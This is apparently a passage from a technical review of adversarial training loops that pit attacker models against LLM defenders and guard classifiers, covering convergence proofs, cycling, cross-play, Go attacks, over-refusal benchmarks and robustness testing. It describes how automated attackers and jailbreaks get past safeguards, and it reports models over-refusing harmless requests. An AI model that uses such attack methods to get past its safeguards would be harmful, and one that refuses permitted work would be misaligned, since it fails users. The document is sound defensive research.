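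The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They find it encouraging that the defender's replies were harmless nearly 100% of the time late in training. But their five trained models still gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, so the models were some way from the theorem's equilibrium.

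### DuoGuard's convergence proof

Deng and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their loop converges to an equilibrium. Their generator *G* writes a text *x̃* with label *y*, and the classifier *C* gives a probability for that label. The objective is

$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim G}\big[-\ln C(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the classifier's loss, and the second is a KL penalty on the generator. The objective is convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the generator's, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues then show that if both models make exact best responses, every two rounds multiply their distance from the equilibrium by at most

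$$k=\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}$$

The loop converges if *k* is below 1. If *k* were ½, for example, the distance would at least halve every two rounds. The number of possible texts has to be finite. α is a lower bound on the generator's probability of writing any particular text, γ on the probability the classifier gives to either label, and δ on a scaling term in the generator's best response.

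Deng and colleagues say that a large enough β will satisfy the condition, without saying how large. Their definitions imply a rough minimum. With *N* possible texts, α cannot exceed 1/*N*, and with two labels, γ cannot exceed ½, so even with the most favourable δ, β has to be greater than 8*N*. A language with only 1,000 possible texts would need a β above 8,000, whereas DuoGuard's β was 0.01. At 8,000, the classifier would have almost no effect on the generator. If the classifier's loss were 3 points higher on one text than on another, the generator would favour the first by a factor of only 1.0004.

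The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop with a small β might still converge, though the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The other assumptions also fail for large neural networks trained on samples. Each update uses limited training steps and texts, so it cannot reach an exact best response. The objective is convex in the classifier's probabilities but not in its weights, which training adjusts, so training can settle on a solution that is far from the best. The proof also assumes that the generator gives every possible text some minimum probability. A real generator writes only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and how the classifier treats the rest depends on how well it generalises.

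DuoGuard's practical algorithm also differs from the proof because it trains the classifier on the seeds and all the mistakes collected so far, not just on the current generator's texts. Deng and colleagues report results only up to the second iteration, which is not enough to check for convergence.

### A cycle with invented numbers

Suppose there are two types of attack, A and B, and the classifier's false-positive budget lets it cover only one of them well. These invented figures give the share of attacks that succeed.

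| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier covers A | 10% | 70% |
| Classifier covers B | 70% | 10% |

The classifier starts by covering A, so the attacker's best response is B, which succeeds 70% of the time. The developer retrains the classifier to cover B, and attack success drops to 10%. The attacker switches to A, and success returns to 70%. The developer retrains the classifier to cover A, which restores the starting position. If both sides keep making best responses, this cycle repeats forever. The developer will see each retraining cut attack success from 70% to 10%, but the classifier will be no better after 100 rounds than it was after two.

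The solution is for both sides to mix their choices. If the classifier covers A for a randomly chosen share *q* of requests and B for the rest, attack A succeeds at a rate of 0.7 − 0.6*q* and attack B at 0.1 + 0.6*q*. With *q* at 0.7, the attacker would choose B and succeed 52% of the time. With *q* at ½, both attacks succeed 40% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by favoring either. The attacker also has to mix evenly, since otherwise the classifier could gain by covering the more common type. These two even mixtures form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

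So a loop can reach an equilibrium and still let through 40% of attacks. Self-RedTeam's guarantee does not apply here because the false-positive budget rules out refusing everything. If the classifier chooses independently each time, an attacker with five attempts would get through at least once about 92% of the time.

More rounds cannot improve on 40%, because the values in the table set that limit. To do better, the developer has to change those values, perhaps with a larger classifier or one that sees more of the conversation, so that covering one type no longer leaves the other exposed.

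### Training against earlier opponents

Without knowing the table, a developer can get close to the even mixture by saving every version of both models and training each new one against the whole pool of earlier opponents. In the example, the first classifier covers A, the first attacker uses B and the second classifier covers B. The second attacker faces a pool with one classifier of each kind, so it succeeds 40% of the time whichever attack it uses. Suppose that a model switches whenever it has no reason to prefer either option. The best attack on the pool then succeeds exactly 40% of the time after an even number of rounds. After an odd number, the rate is 40% plus 30 points divided by the number of rounds, which gives 50% after three rounds, 46% after five and about 41% after 31.

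The pool as a whole approaches the equilibrium, but each classifier in it still covers only one type of attack, so a developer who deploys just the newest one is as exposed as before. To avoid this, the developer would have to pick a classifier from the pool at random for each request, or train a final one on an even mix of both attacks and hope that it covers each about half as well.

Drawing opponents evenly from the pool wastes effort on versions that models no longer learn from. A more selective method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), plays every saved attacker against every saved defender, records the results in a table and computes the equilibrium mixture from it. New models then train against that mixture. In the example, the table is complete after two rounds, and its solution is the even mixture.

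*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train a guard for agents. The guard checks each action before the agent takes it and explains any rejection in a message that the attacker can also read. The attacker and guard are both language models whose weights stay fixed. Each has a library of written advice, which another model revises after each round. Man and colleagues solve the table of attack success rates for the two mixtures and add a small chance of drawing any other saved version. Because the table covers only attacks, they test the guard separately on harmless tasks.

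On new scenarios, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time against a guard trained only against the latest attacker, and 31.1% against the one trained on a mixture of current and earlier attackers. When the attacker never updated, the rate was 35.8%, so updating the attacker brought no benefit unless the guard also trained against earlier versions. Each method was trained only once, and differences of five points could be partly luck. CoER's mixture of current and earlier opponents also gave only a small improvement.

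A guard that had no learned advice and rejected actions with a fixed message stopped attacks about as well as FORK's guard, at 30.3%. Under attack, the agent finished 58.6% of its tasks with the fixed-message guard and 68.4% with FORK's, so in this test the loop mainly made the guard less disruptive.

### Telling the patterns apart

The success rate of the newest attacker against the newest defender is the easiest figure to track, but it can be very misleading. Cross-play, which tests every saved attacker against every saved defender, is much more informative.

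| Pattern | Newest attacker against newest defender | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Steady | Later versions do about as well as earlier ones against the same opponents |
| Cycling | Rises and falls repeatedly | Old attackers fail against one defender and succeed against a later one, again and again |
| Forgetting | May look healthy | Old attackers regain success against newer defenders |
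| One side overpowering the other | Stays near 0% or 100% | The losing side's newer versions do no better than its old ones |

Cycling and forgetting are easy to confuse because old attacks start working again in both. To tell them apart, a developer can retrain the defender on old and new attacks together, then test it at the original false-positive rate. If the defender now resists both, it had forgotten the old attacks. If it still can't resist one without becoming more vulnerable to the other, there is a real trade-off like the one in the example, and the loop will keep cycling.

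A plateau has at least two possible explanations. The defender may be as good as its design allows, or the attacker may be stuck, perhaps because its attacks have become less varied. The developer can train a new attacker from a different starting point to find out. GPT-Red's falling success against OpenAI's successive models is also ambiguous, since the models could have become stronger or GPT-Red could have stopped finding new attacks.

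When one side overpowers the other, more groups of attempts earn identical rewards, which provide no training signal. The share of these groups often rises before the success rate reaches its limit, so it is an early warning.

### Cross-play in FORK

Man and colleagues tested every attacker version against every guard version on their 65 training scenarios. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked. With no guard, the average success rate was about 97%. The initial guard, which had written instructions but no learned advice, reduced it to 51.0%. The first update to the guard lowered it to 36.5% and the second to 32.7%. It stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% after the remaining two updates. The agent finished between 81.5% and 85.6% of its harmless tasks throughout, so the guard did not improve by blocking everything.

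These results are in-sample, measured on the same scenarios used for training. They show how the two sides developed, but not how well the guard would handle new attacks.

Results plateaued overall. Each new attacker still did slightly better than the previous one against the current guard, but by only one to three scenarios (1.6 to 4.7 percentage points). The guard may also have forgotten some earlier defenses, even though the pool was supposed to prevent this. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guard from the second update and at least 39.1% against the guard from the third. The difference is only about five scenarios in a single run, so it may be chance.

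No attacker was the strongest against every guard, which is a good reason to keep earlier attackers. Man and colleagues deployed the guard from the second update, which had the lowest average and worst-case attack success. Without the cross-play table, they might well have deployed the guard from the last update.

### An arms race in AgentSafeEvo

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained the weights of both models and found a different pattern. The attacker writes whole tasks for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return. The agent earns a point for staying safe and another for completing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average reward.

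One study tested attackers and defending agents from several stages of training on 100 held-out seeds. Against the original agent, the initial attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time and the final attacker 92.6%. The final attacker's success rate was 49.8% against the final agent. Later attackers did better against every agent, and later agents did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of cycling or forgetting.

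Both models improved greatly during training, but the current attacker's success rate against the current agent only went from 55.8% to 49.8%. A developer who looked only at that comparison might have concluded that the training had achieved very little. The attacker also got better at attacking models it had not faced in training, with its success rate rising from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

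Wang and colleagues also compared a frozen attacker with one that kept learning. The frozen attacker still wrote new tasks during training, so the difference between the two comes from updating the attacker's weights. The last column adds a method that gives more influence to tasks where the agent's results vary between attempts.

| Test | Frozen attacker | Updated attacker | Updated attacker and weighting |
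|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, Agent-SafetyBench | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded, MCP Security Bench | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, ALFWorld | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |

Updating the attacker reduced attack success by 8 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other, and the agent also became better at ordinary tasks. This is fairly strong evidence for continuing to train the attacker. The comparison Wang and colleagues emphasise, between 31.0% and 17.8%, overstates the benefit because it also includes the effect of the weighting.

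The weighting is an attempt to keep the attacker from overpowering the agent. Each task's updates are multiplied by

$$w_i = 1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma}}{\max_j\left|\sigma_j-\bar{\sigma}\right|}$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on task *i*, σ̄ is the average over the tasks written from the same seed, and λ sets the strength. Suppose the attacker writes two tasks and the agent attempts each four times. It fails completely on every attempt at one task, earning −2 each time, and on the other it earns 2 twice and −2 twice. The standard deviations are 0 and 2, so with λ at 0.5 the weights are 0.5 and 1.5.

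The agent can learn only from the second task, but the attacker earns more reward from the first. Before weighting, the attacker's updates push it towards the first task and away from the second with equal force. Weighting halves the push towards the first task but strengthens the push away from the second. This changes the size of the attacker's updates but not their direction, so it is hard to say why the method works. When Wang and colleagues applied the weighting to the attacker alone, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, to 14.1%, but accuracy on ALFWorld dropped to 29.1%.

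### Nine rounds of Go

The longest and oldest of these experiments uses the board game Go, which avoids several problems that make language models hard to study. The winner is determined by the rules, so there are no judging errors, and the game is zero-sum, with no harmless requests to refuse. The best programs also play far better than people. Even so, researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The attacker tricks KataGo into misjudging a ring-shaped group of stones, an error that human players can easily avoid.

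In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness with nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker against the new version of KataGo. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

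KataGo soon learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the last attacker, which trained for longer than the others, won 42% of its games against the final version even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

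The researchers then trained a new attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack and had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. This training used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The new attacker won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat, but mainly when it examined many positions per move.

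The experiment also produced some false plateaus. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, but the final attacker beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions had seemed robust only because the earlier attackers got stuck during training.

All nine attackers used some form of the ring attack, and the new one rediscovered it. The differences between these forms look minor to a human player, but KataGo had to learn to handle each form separately. This may be the most worrying result for language models, because an idea can take many more forms in language than on a Go board. KataGo's developer also added examples of the known attacks to the program's regular training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

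They suggested finding ways to train a wide variety of attackers with less compute, and using methods such as PSRO, which maintain a population of strategies. Researchers working on language models have since worked on both. FORK selects opponents much as PSRO does, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders. In FORK's main tests, the attacker is a different model that adapts as it reads the guard's messages but was not trained against the finished guard. Man and colleagues accept that an attacker trained against it might find other failures, as the new attacker did in Go.

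## Keeping harmless requests from being refused

In a basic red-teaming loop, the attacker supplies harmful prompts and training rewards the defender for refusing them. If training rewards nothing else, the defender can score perfectly by refusing everything, as the Qwen Team found when it trained a policy with its guard model's verdict as the only reward.

Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data stops the defender from refusing everything, but the defender may still refuse whatever looks like an attack. Harmless requests that look like attacks are rare in ordinary data. If they make up one in 1,000 harmless training prompts, a defender that refuses all of them and answers the rest still gets 99.9% of the harmless prompts right, so training does little to correct it.

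*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the refusal of harmless requests to innocuous words and phrases that appear in harmful training prompts. "Inject", "drop" and "execute" can appear in a request for help with a cyberattack, but they are also common in database programming. A model that learns to refuse prompts containing these words will refuse ordinary programming questions too.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on only harmful prompts, giving a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for any refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on refusals mixed with answers to prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The finished model refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous.

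### A million invented conversations

Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones, because harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 95 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 4,000 harmless conversations, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. At 0.05%, it blocks about 500 harmless conversations, and about 16% of its blocks are correct.

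Catching the other five harmful conversations would hardly help. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 17% of the blocks would be correct. For half to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on the harm the classifier is meant to stop. At 0.05%, it wrongly blocks about five conversations for each harmful one it catches, which may be acceptable for stopping weapons instructions but not insults. At 0.4%, it wrongly blocks about 42 for each one it catches.

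### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

XSTest and OR-Bench measure the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The harmless types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and violence in games. A prompt might ask how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 borderline prompts and a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, of about 1,300.

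Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on both sets in August 2026, with one reply per prompt. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judges from other companies' model families agreed that it was one. The last column gives refusals of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT collection, which shares its name with the judge described earlier.

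| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models, but OR-Bench-Hard still shows large ones. Gemini 3 Flash refused almost as many harmful requests as Haiku 4.5 but less than a quarter as many harmless ones, so a model can refuse most plain harmful requests without refusing a third of the borderline ones. But the harmful requests were not disguised, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the models resist attacks.

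The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that Anthropic's classifier blocked, which were another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3% of StrongREJECT. A user sending the OR-Bench-Hard prompts would therefore have been refused 23.6% of the time. Nearly three quarters of those refusals came from the classifier, so training the policy to refuse less would not remove them.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Over Jordan's whole collection, GPT-5 mini's rate was 32.8% when a program checked the start of each reply for typical refusal phrases, but 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. Opus 5 tends to refuse in a more conversational way, and its rate was 7.0% by the program's count and 11.5% by the judges'.

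Refusal rates on benchmarks are usually much higher than on real traffic because every benchmark prompt is borderline. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is borderline, and a model refuses 20% of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. It then refuses about 0.03% of real requests. Most users would never notice, but a toxicologist or crime novelist might send mostly borderline requests and see a refusal rate closer to 20%.

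General benchmarks can also miss the subjects that matter to a particular group. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research prompts, notes that developers advertise falling false-refusal rates without shared evidence for scientific work. It also questions whether a refusal rate is enough to describe safety, and uses Youden's J, which is normally recall minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

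For agents, over-refusal can mean failing to take an action the user wanted. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) presents scenarios in which an agent must either go ahead or hold back. Across 30 test conditions, models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The test cases concentrate on difficult decisions, so these rates don't describe everyday work. They do suggest current models err heavily on the side of caution.

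### Harmless counterparts to each attack

The most direct remedy is to train on harmless prompts that look like the attacks. DARWIN's guard blocked far more harmless requests when its training data lacked disguised harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found a similar effect in policy models. Its method extracts the harmless words and phrases from harmful prompts and builds new harmless prompts around them. Using Alpaca as the harmless training data led to strong over-refusal, while using these matched prompts led to much less, with fewer examples.

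The developer also needs good answers to these prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples four of the model's own replies to each disguised harmless prompt and trains on one that isn't a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts produced at least one usable answer. If the refusals had been spread randomly across the prompts, 99.9% would have. The model must therefore refuse some prompts almost every time, and the method drops these from training even though they most need correcting. Another model could write the missing answers.

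*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, March 2026) built harmless counterparts into a loop. The paper is about the instruction hierarchy, which determines which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. If the system message says to keep a PIN secret, the model should not reveal it when the user asks.

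Guo and colleagues identify over-refusal as a shortcut that models learn from such tasks. A model can pass every test about secret passwords by refusing whenever a password comes up. One part of the dataset therefore counts refusing a harmless request as a failure. For example, the system message might include a password labeled as not confidential, while the attacker rewrites a harmless request for that password so that it looks forbidden.

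The attacker is a frozen model without safety training. For each task, it drafts a message, tests it on the current defender and revises it based on the verdict until it runs out of attempts. The examples still become harder as the defender improves. A short program, written before the attack, grades every reply, so the attacker can't exploit a judge's mistakes.

The researchers trained GPT-5 mini on this dataset, then repeated the training without some of the tasks. Higher scores are better in every column, so a higher over-refusal score means fewer needless refusals.

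| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| No over-refusal tasks | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| No over-refusal or single-rule tasks | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

Including the over-refusal tasks lowered robustness and safety by less than two points each, but raised the over-refusal score by about 12 points and helpfulness by 16. For most purposes, those gains far outweigh the losses. Removing the single-rule tasks along with the over-refusal tasks recovered much of the lost helpfulness. The single-rule tasks include keeping a password or PIN secret, so they probably caused much of the shortcut.

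### Rewards for helping

Training on harmless prompts reduces over-refusal only if the reward favors answering them well. CoER does this by rewarding the policy for finishing a task safely, and Wen and colleagues do it by penalizing refusals of safe requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a finer-grained reward, in which a judge scores replies to harmless prompts on how well they address the request and how detailed they are, so a vague answer gets a lower reward than a useful one.

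The table compares this method with earlier ones on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first two numeric columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last two give the share of harmless prompts the model answered.

| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | WildJailbreak harmless | XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
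| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Helpfulness reward, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Helpfulness reward, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

After training against the smaller attacker, the policy resisted far more attacks than the original model and answered just as many XSTest prompts. Training against the larger attacker made the policy more robust but lowered its answer rate on disguised harmless prompts to 88.8%. The harmless prompts used in training were not disguised, which may explain why the answer rate fell more on disguised prompts than on XSTest. Training on harmless prompts disguised by the same attacker might have prevented some of this drop.

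The Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures come from an earlier paper by Paulus and colleagues, so differences in testing could explain small gaps between the methods. But the gap of more than ten points on XSTest is probably real.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) try to improve the policy's reasoning about ambiguous requests. They found that reasoning models seldom considered a harmful interpretation of a prompt, and tended to give harmful answers when they did. Their system, SEAR, rewards the policy for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. A separate reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts keeps the policy from refusing everything.

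Adding the rewards for the reasoning and the answer into one score for the whole output made the reasoning increasingly harmful and the answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Scoring the two parts separately made training stable, and Kim and Kumar report the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of similar size. But the reasoning can contain harmful material, so a developer would need to hide it from users.

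### Revising an answer instead of blocking it

A classifier that blocks replies can only add to the policy's refusals. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the classifier with a feedback model that can also prompt the policy to answer. Their system, WaltzRL, starts both models from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy writes a reply, and the feedback model labels it unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the label is unsafe or over-refusing, the policy receives written advice and generates one more reply.

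The policy earns a reward *R_c* of 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

$$R_f = \alpha\,\big[R_c(\text{revised}) - R_c(\text{first})\big]\,L + \lambda L + \gamma F$$

where *L* is 1 if it labelled the first reply correctly, *F* is 1 if its output has the right format, and the Greek letters set the weights. Advice that turns a needless refusal into a good answer makes the bracket 1. Advice that spoils a good reply makes it −1, but the feedback model must have mislabelled that reply to request a revision, so *L* is 0 and the penalty disappears.

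The first training stage, which changes only the feedback model, still uses λ to discourage such mistakes. In the second stage, both models train and λ is 0, so spoiling a good reply gets the same reward as leaving it alone. This seems to have done little damage, since the trained feedback model triggered revisions on only 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 42.6% before training.

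The table gives average rates over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 is a classifier that blocks unsafe content. "Policy trained alone" refers to the policy trained with the reward *R_c* and no feedback model.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original policy, Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
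| Policy trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Policy trained alone, Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Untrained feedback model | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

WaltzRL scores best on both over-refusal and attack success, but its feedback model explains only a little of the drop in over-refusal. Training the policy alone cut over-refusal from 25.7% to 8.6%, and WaltzRL lowered it by one more percentage point. WaltzRL improved safety more, reducing attack success from 12.2% to 3.7%. The feedback model is the same size as the policy and has to run alongside it, reading every reply.

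Adding Llama Guard 4 raised refusals of harmless prompts by 4.1 percentage points for the original policy and 6.3 for the trained one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safeguard increases over-refusal more when over-refusal is already low. Much of the difference arises because the trained policy gives the guard more answers to block. The guard blocked 5.5% of the harmless prompts that the original policy had answered and 6.9% of those that the trained policy had answered.

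### Thresholds and release rules

A developer can tune a classifier's threshold on real traffic without labelling all of it. Reviewers only need to read the blocked conversations, since every false positive is among them. In the traffic example, they would read about 600 conversations out of a million at the lower rate. Their review measures the false-positive rate but not the recall.

Under a release rule, the developer sets a maximum false-positive rate before training begins and releases a new classifier only if its recall is high enough within that limit. Without such a rule, small increases can accumulate unnoticed. If the false-positive rate starts at 0.05% and rises by 0.05 percentage points each round, it reaches 0.4% after seven rounds. Sharma and colleagues used such limits to choose their thresholds. For a policy model, the rule can only reject versions that refuse too much.

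Checking that a classifier meets a low limit on false positives takes a lot of data. If the limit is 0.05%, a classifier exactly at the limit would block an average of two or three out of 5,000 harmless conversations. One with twice that rate would block five on average, but would still have about a one-in-eight chance of blocking two or fewer and appearing to meet the limit. With 100,000 conversations, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues had far more data than a typical test set provides because they compared refusals during each system's first week on production traffic.

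A limit on false alarms also has to specify whether it applies to model calls or to whole tasks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an alarm that predicts when an agent is about to leak information. The researchers set its threshold so that about 5% of harmless model calls raised an alarm. Because an agent makes many calls in one task, a much larger share of tasks had at least one false alarm. For example, if a task has 20 independent calls, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each call gives a 64% chance of at least one during the task. When the researchers limited false alarms to about 5% of tasks, the alarm caught only about a third of leaking tasks before the first leak.

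### When robustness costs helpfulness

Robustness and helpfulness can improve together. WaltzRL reduced both successful attacks and needless refusals, and the helpfulness reward more than halved successful HarmBench attacks without lowering the share of XSTest prompts answered. But over-refusal tends to fall most on tests that resemble the training data. WaltzRL trained on prompts from OR-Bench, and its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. On the harmless prompts in another benchmark, FORTRESS, it fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%, although there was less room to improve.

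IH-Challenge shows the same pattern. GPT-5 mini's over-refusal score (higher is better) rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on the dataset's own tasks but barely changed on similar tasks from TensorTrust, going from 0.91 to 0.90. The TensorTrust result is still good because average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over the same training. It suggests that harmless counterparts can prevent new over-refusal without removing existing over-refusal.

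*CHASE* reports the clearest case of training that makes a policy refuse many harmless requests. The training reduced the average score of five unfamiliar kinds of attack by 43.2%, but the policy then answered only 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts about games and similar settings, and 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a deliberate boundary, because jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play. That boundary might suit a bank's chatbot, but not a general assistant that people use to write stories. Their defence also doesn't explain why the policy answered only 24% of prompts with figures of speech and 44% of those with double meanings, neither of which involves role-play.

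Safety training can also make a model less useful in ways that the refusal rate doesn't measure. The CHASE policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in categories that need reasoning. After IH-Challenge training, GPT-5 mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66% on questions typical of ChatGPT use, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and mathematics scores did not fall, so a developer who checked only those and the refusal rate would have missed the decline.

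## Testing whether the robustness holds

By the end of a successful loop, the training attacker rarely beats the defender. This is weak evidence of how well other attackers would do, because training rewarded the defender for stopping that one. The defender may have learned to stop only that attacker's methods, as happened in the Active Attacks experiment, or the attacker may have got stuck, as happened in Go.

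Better tests use attacks that were not used in training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of these defences.

### Five tests and what each can show

The table starts with the test that shows the least about how hard a system is to break. It ends with real traffic because that is the only test with real attackers, though it doesn't show what they could do with more effort.

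| Test | What a good result shows | What to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed old attacks | The update works on known attacks | Share missed, at a fixed false-positive rate | The defender may have memorised them |
| Held-out attack families | Resistance carries over to other kinds of attack | Success rate for each family | The "new" families may resemble the old ones |
| Freshly trained adaptive attacker | A new automated attack takes a lot of effort | Attempts and compute per success | The attacker may be weak or stuck |
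| Human experts | People with their own ideas also struggle | Hours and attempts per success, with severity | Few people take part, for a limited time |
| Real traffic | Actual attackers rarely succeed | Successes and attempts detected | Undetected attempts are missing |

Replaying known attacks is an easy and effective way to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that its updated classifier blocked that exploit in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one exploit, and a slightly different one might still work.

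For a held-out test, the developer has to leave a whole family of attacks out of training, because a random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. Even an easy version of this test can reveal problems. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an AI agent repeatedly retrained a 12-billion-parameter model that lacked its usual refusals. The agent could check its progress on 338 questions, and the chosen version was then tested on 337 new ones from the same two benchmarks. Harmful help fell from 470 of 663 judgments to 1, but refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348, or about 7%, which exceeded the experiment's limit of five percentage points.

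Reporting each attack family separately matters because an attacker can choose the one that works best. If nine families each succeeded 1% of the time and a tenth succeeded 60% of the time, the average would be 6.9%, but an attacker using the tenth would still succeed 60% of the time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judges recheck every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but more got through than the overall figures indicated.

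A freshly trained attacker should start from a model that has never faced the defender. Cross-play between saved checkpoints doesn't meet this condition, since all the attackers come from the same loop. The developer also has to report how much effort went into the attack, because a failed attack after an hour of training on one graphics card is very little evidence of robustness.

Human experts can try things that an automated attacker would not, but software can also succeed where they fail. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Human attackers had fully succeeded only once in thousands of hours of attempts.

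### From a success rate to a cost

In an invented example, each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

An attack success rate of only 0.1% per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.005% per attempt. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 attempts with no successes.

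This calculation is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps rewording a bad idea will do worse, because all 1,000 attempts may fail together. Requests also differ in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. An average of 0.1% could mean that one request in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, in which case repeating a request achieves nothing.

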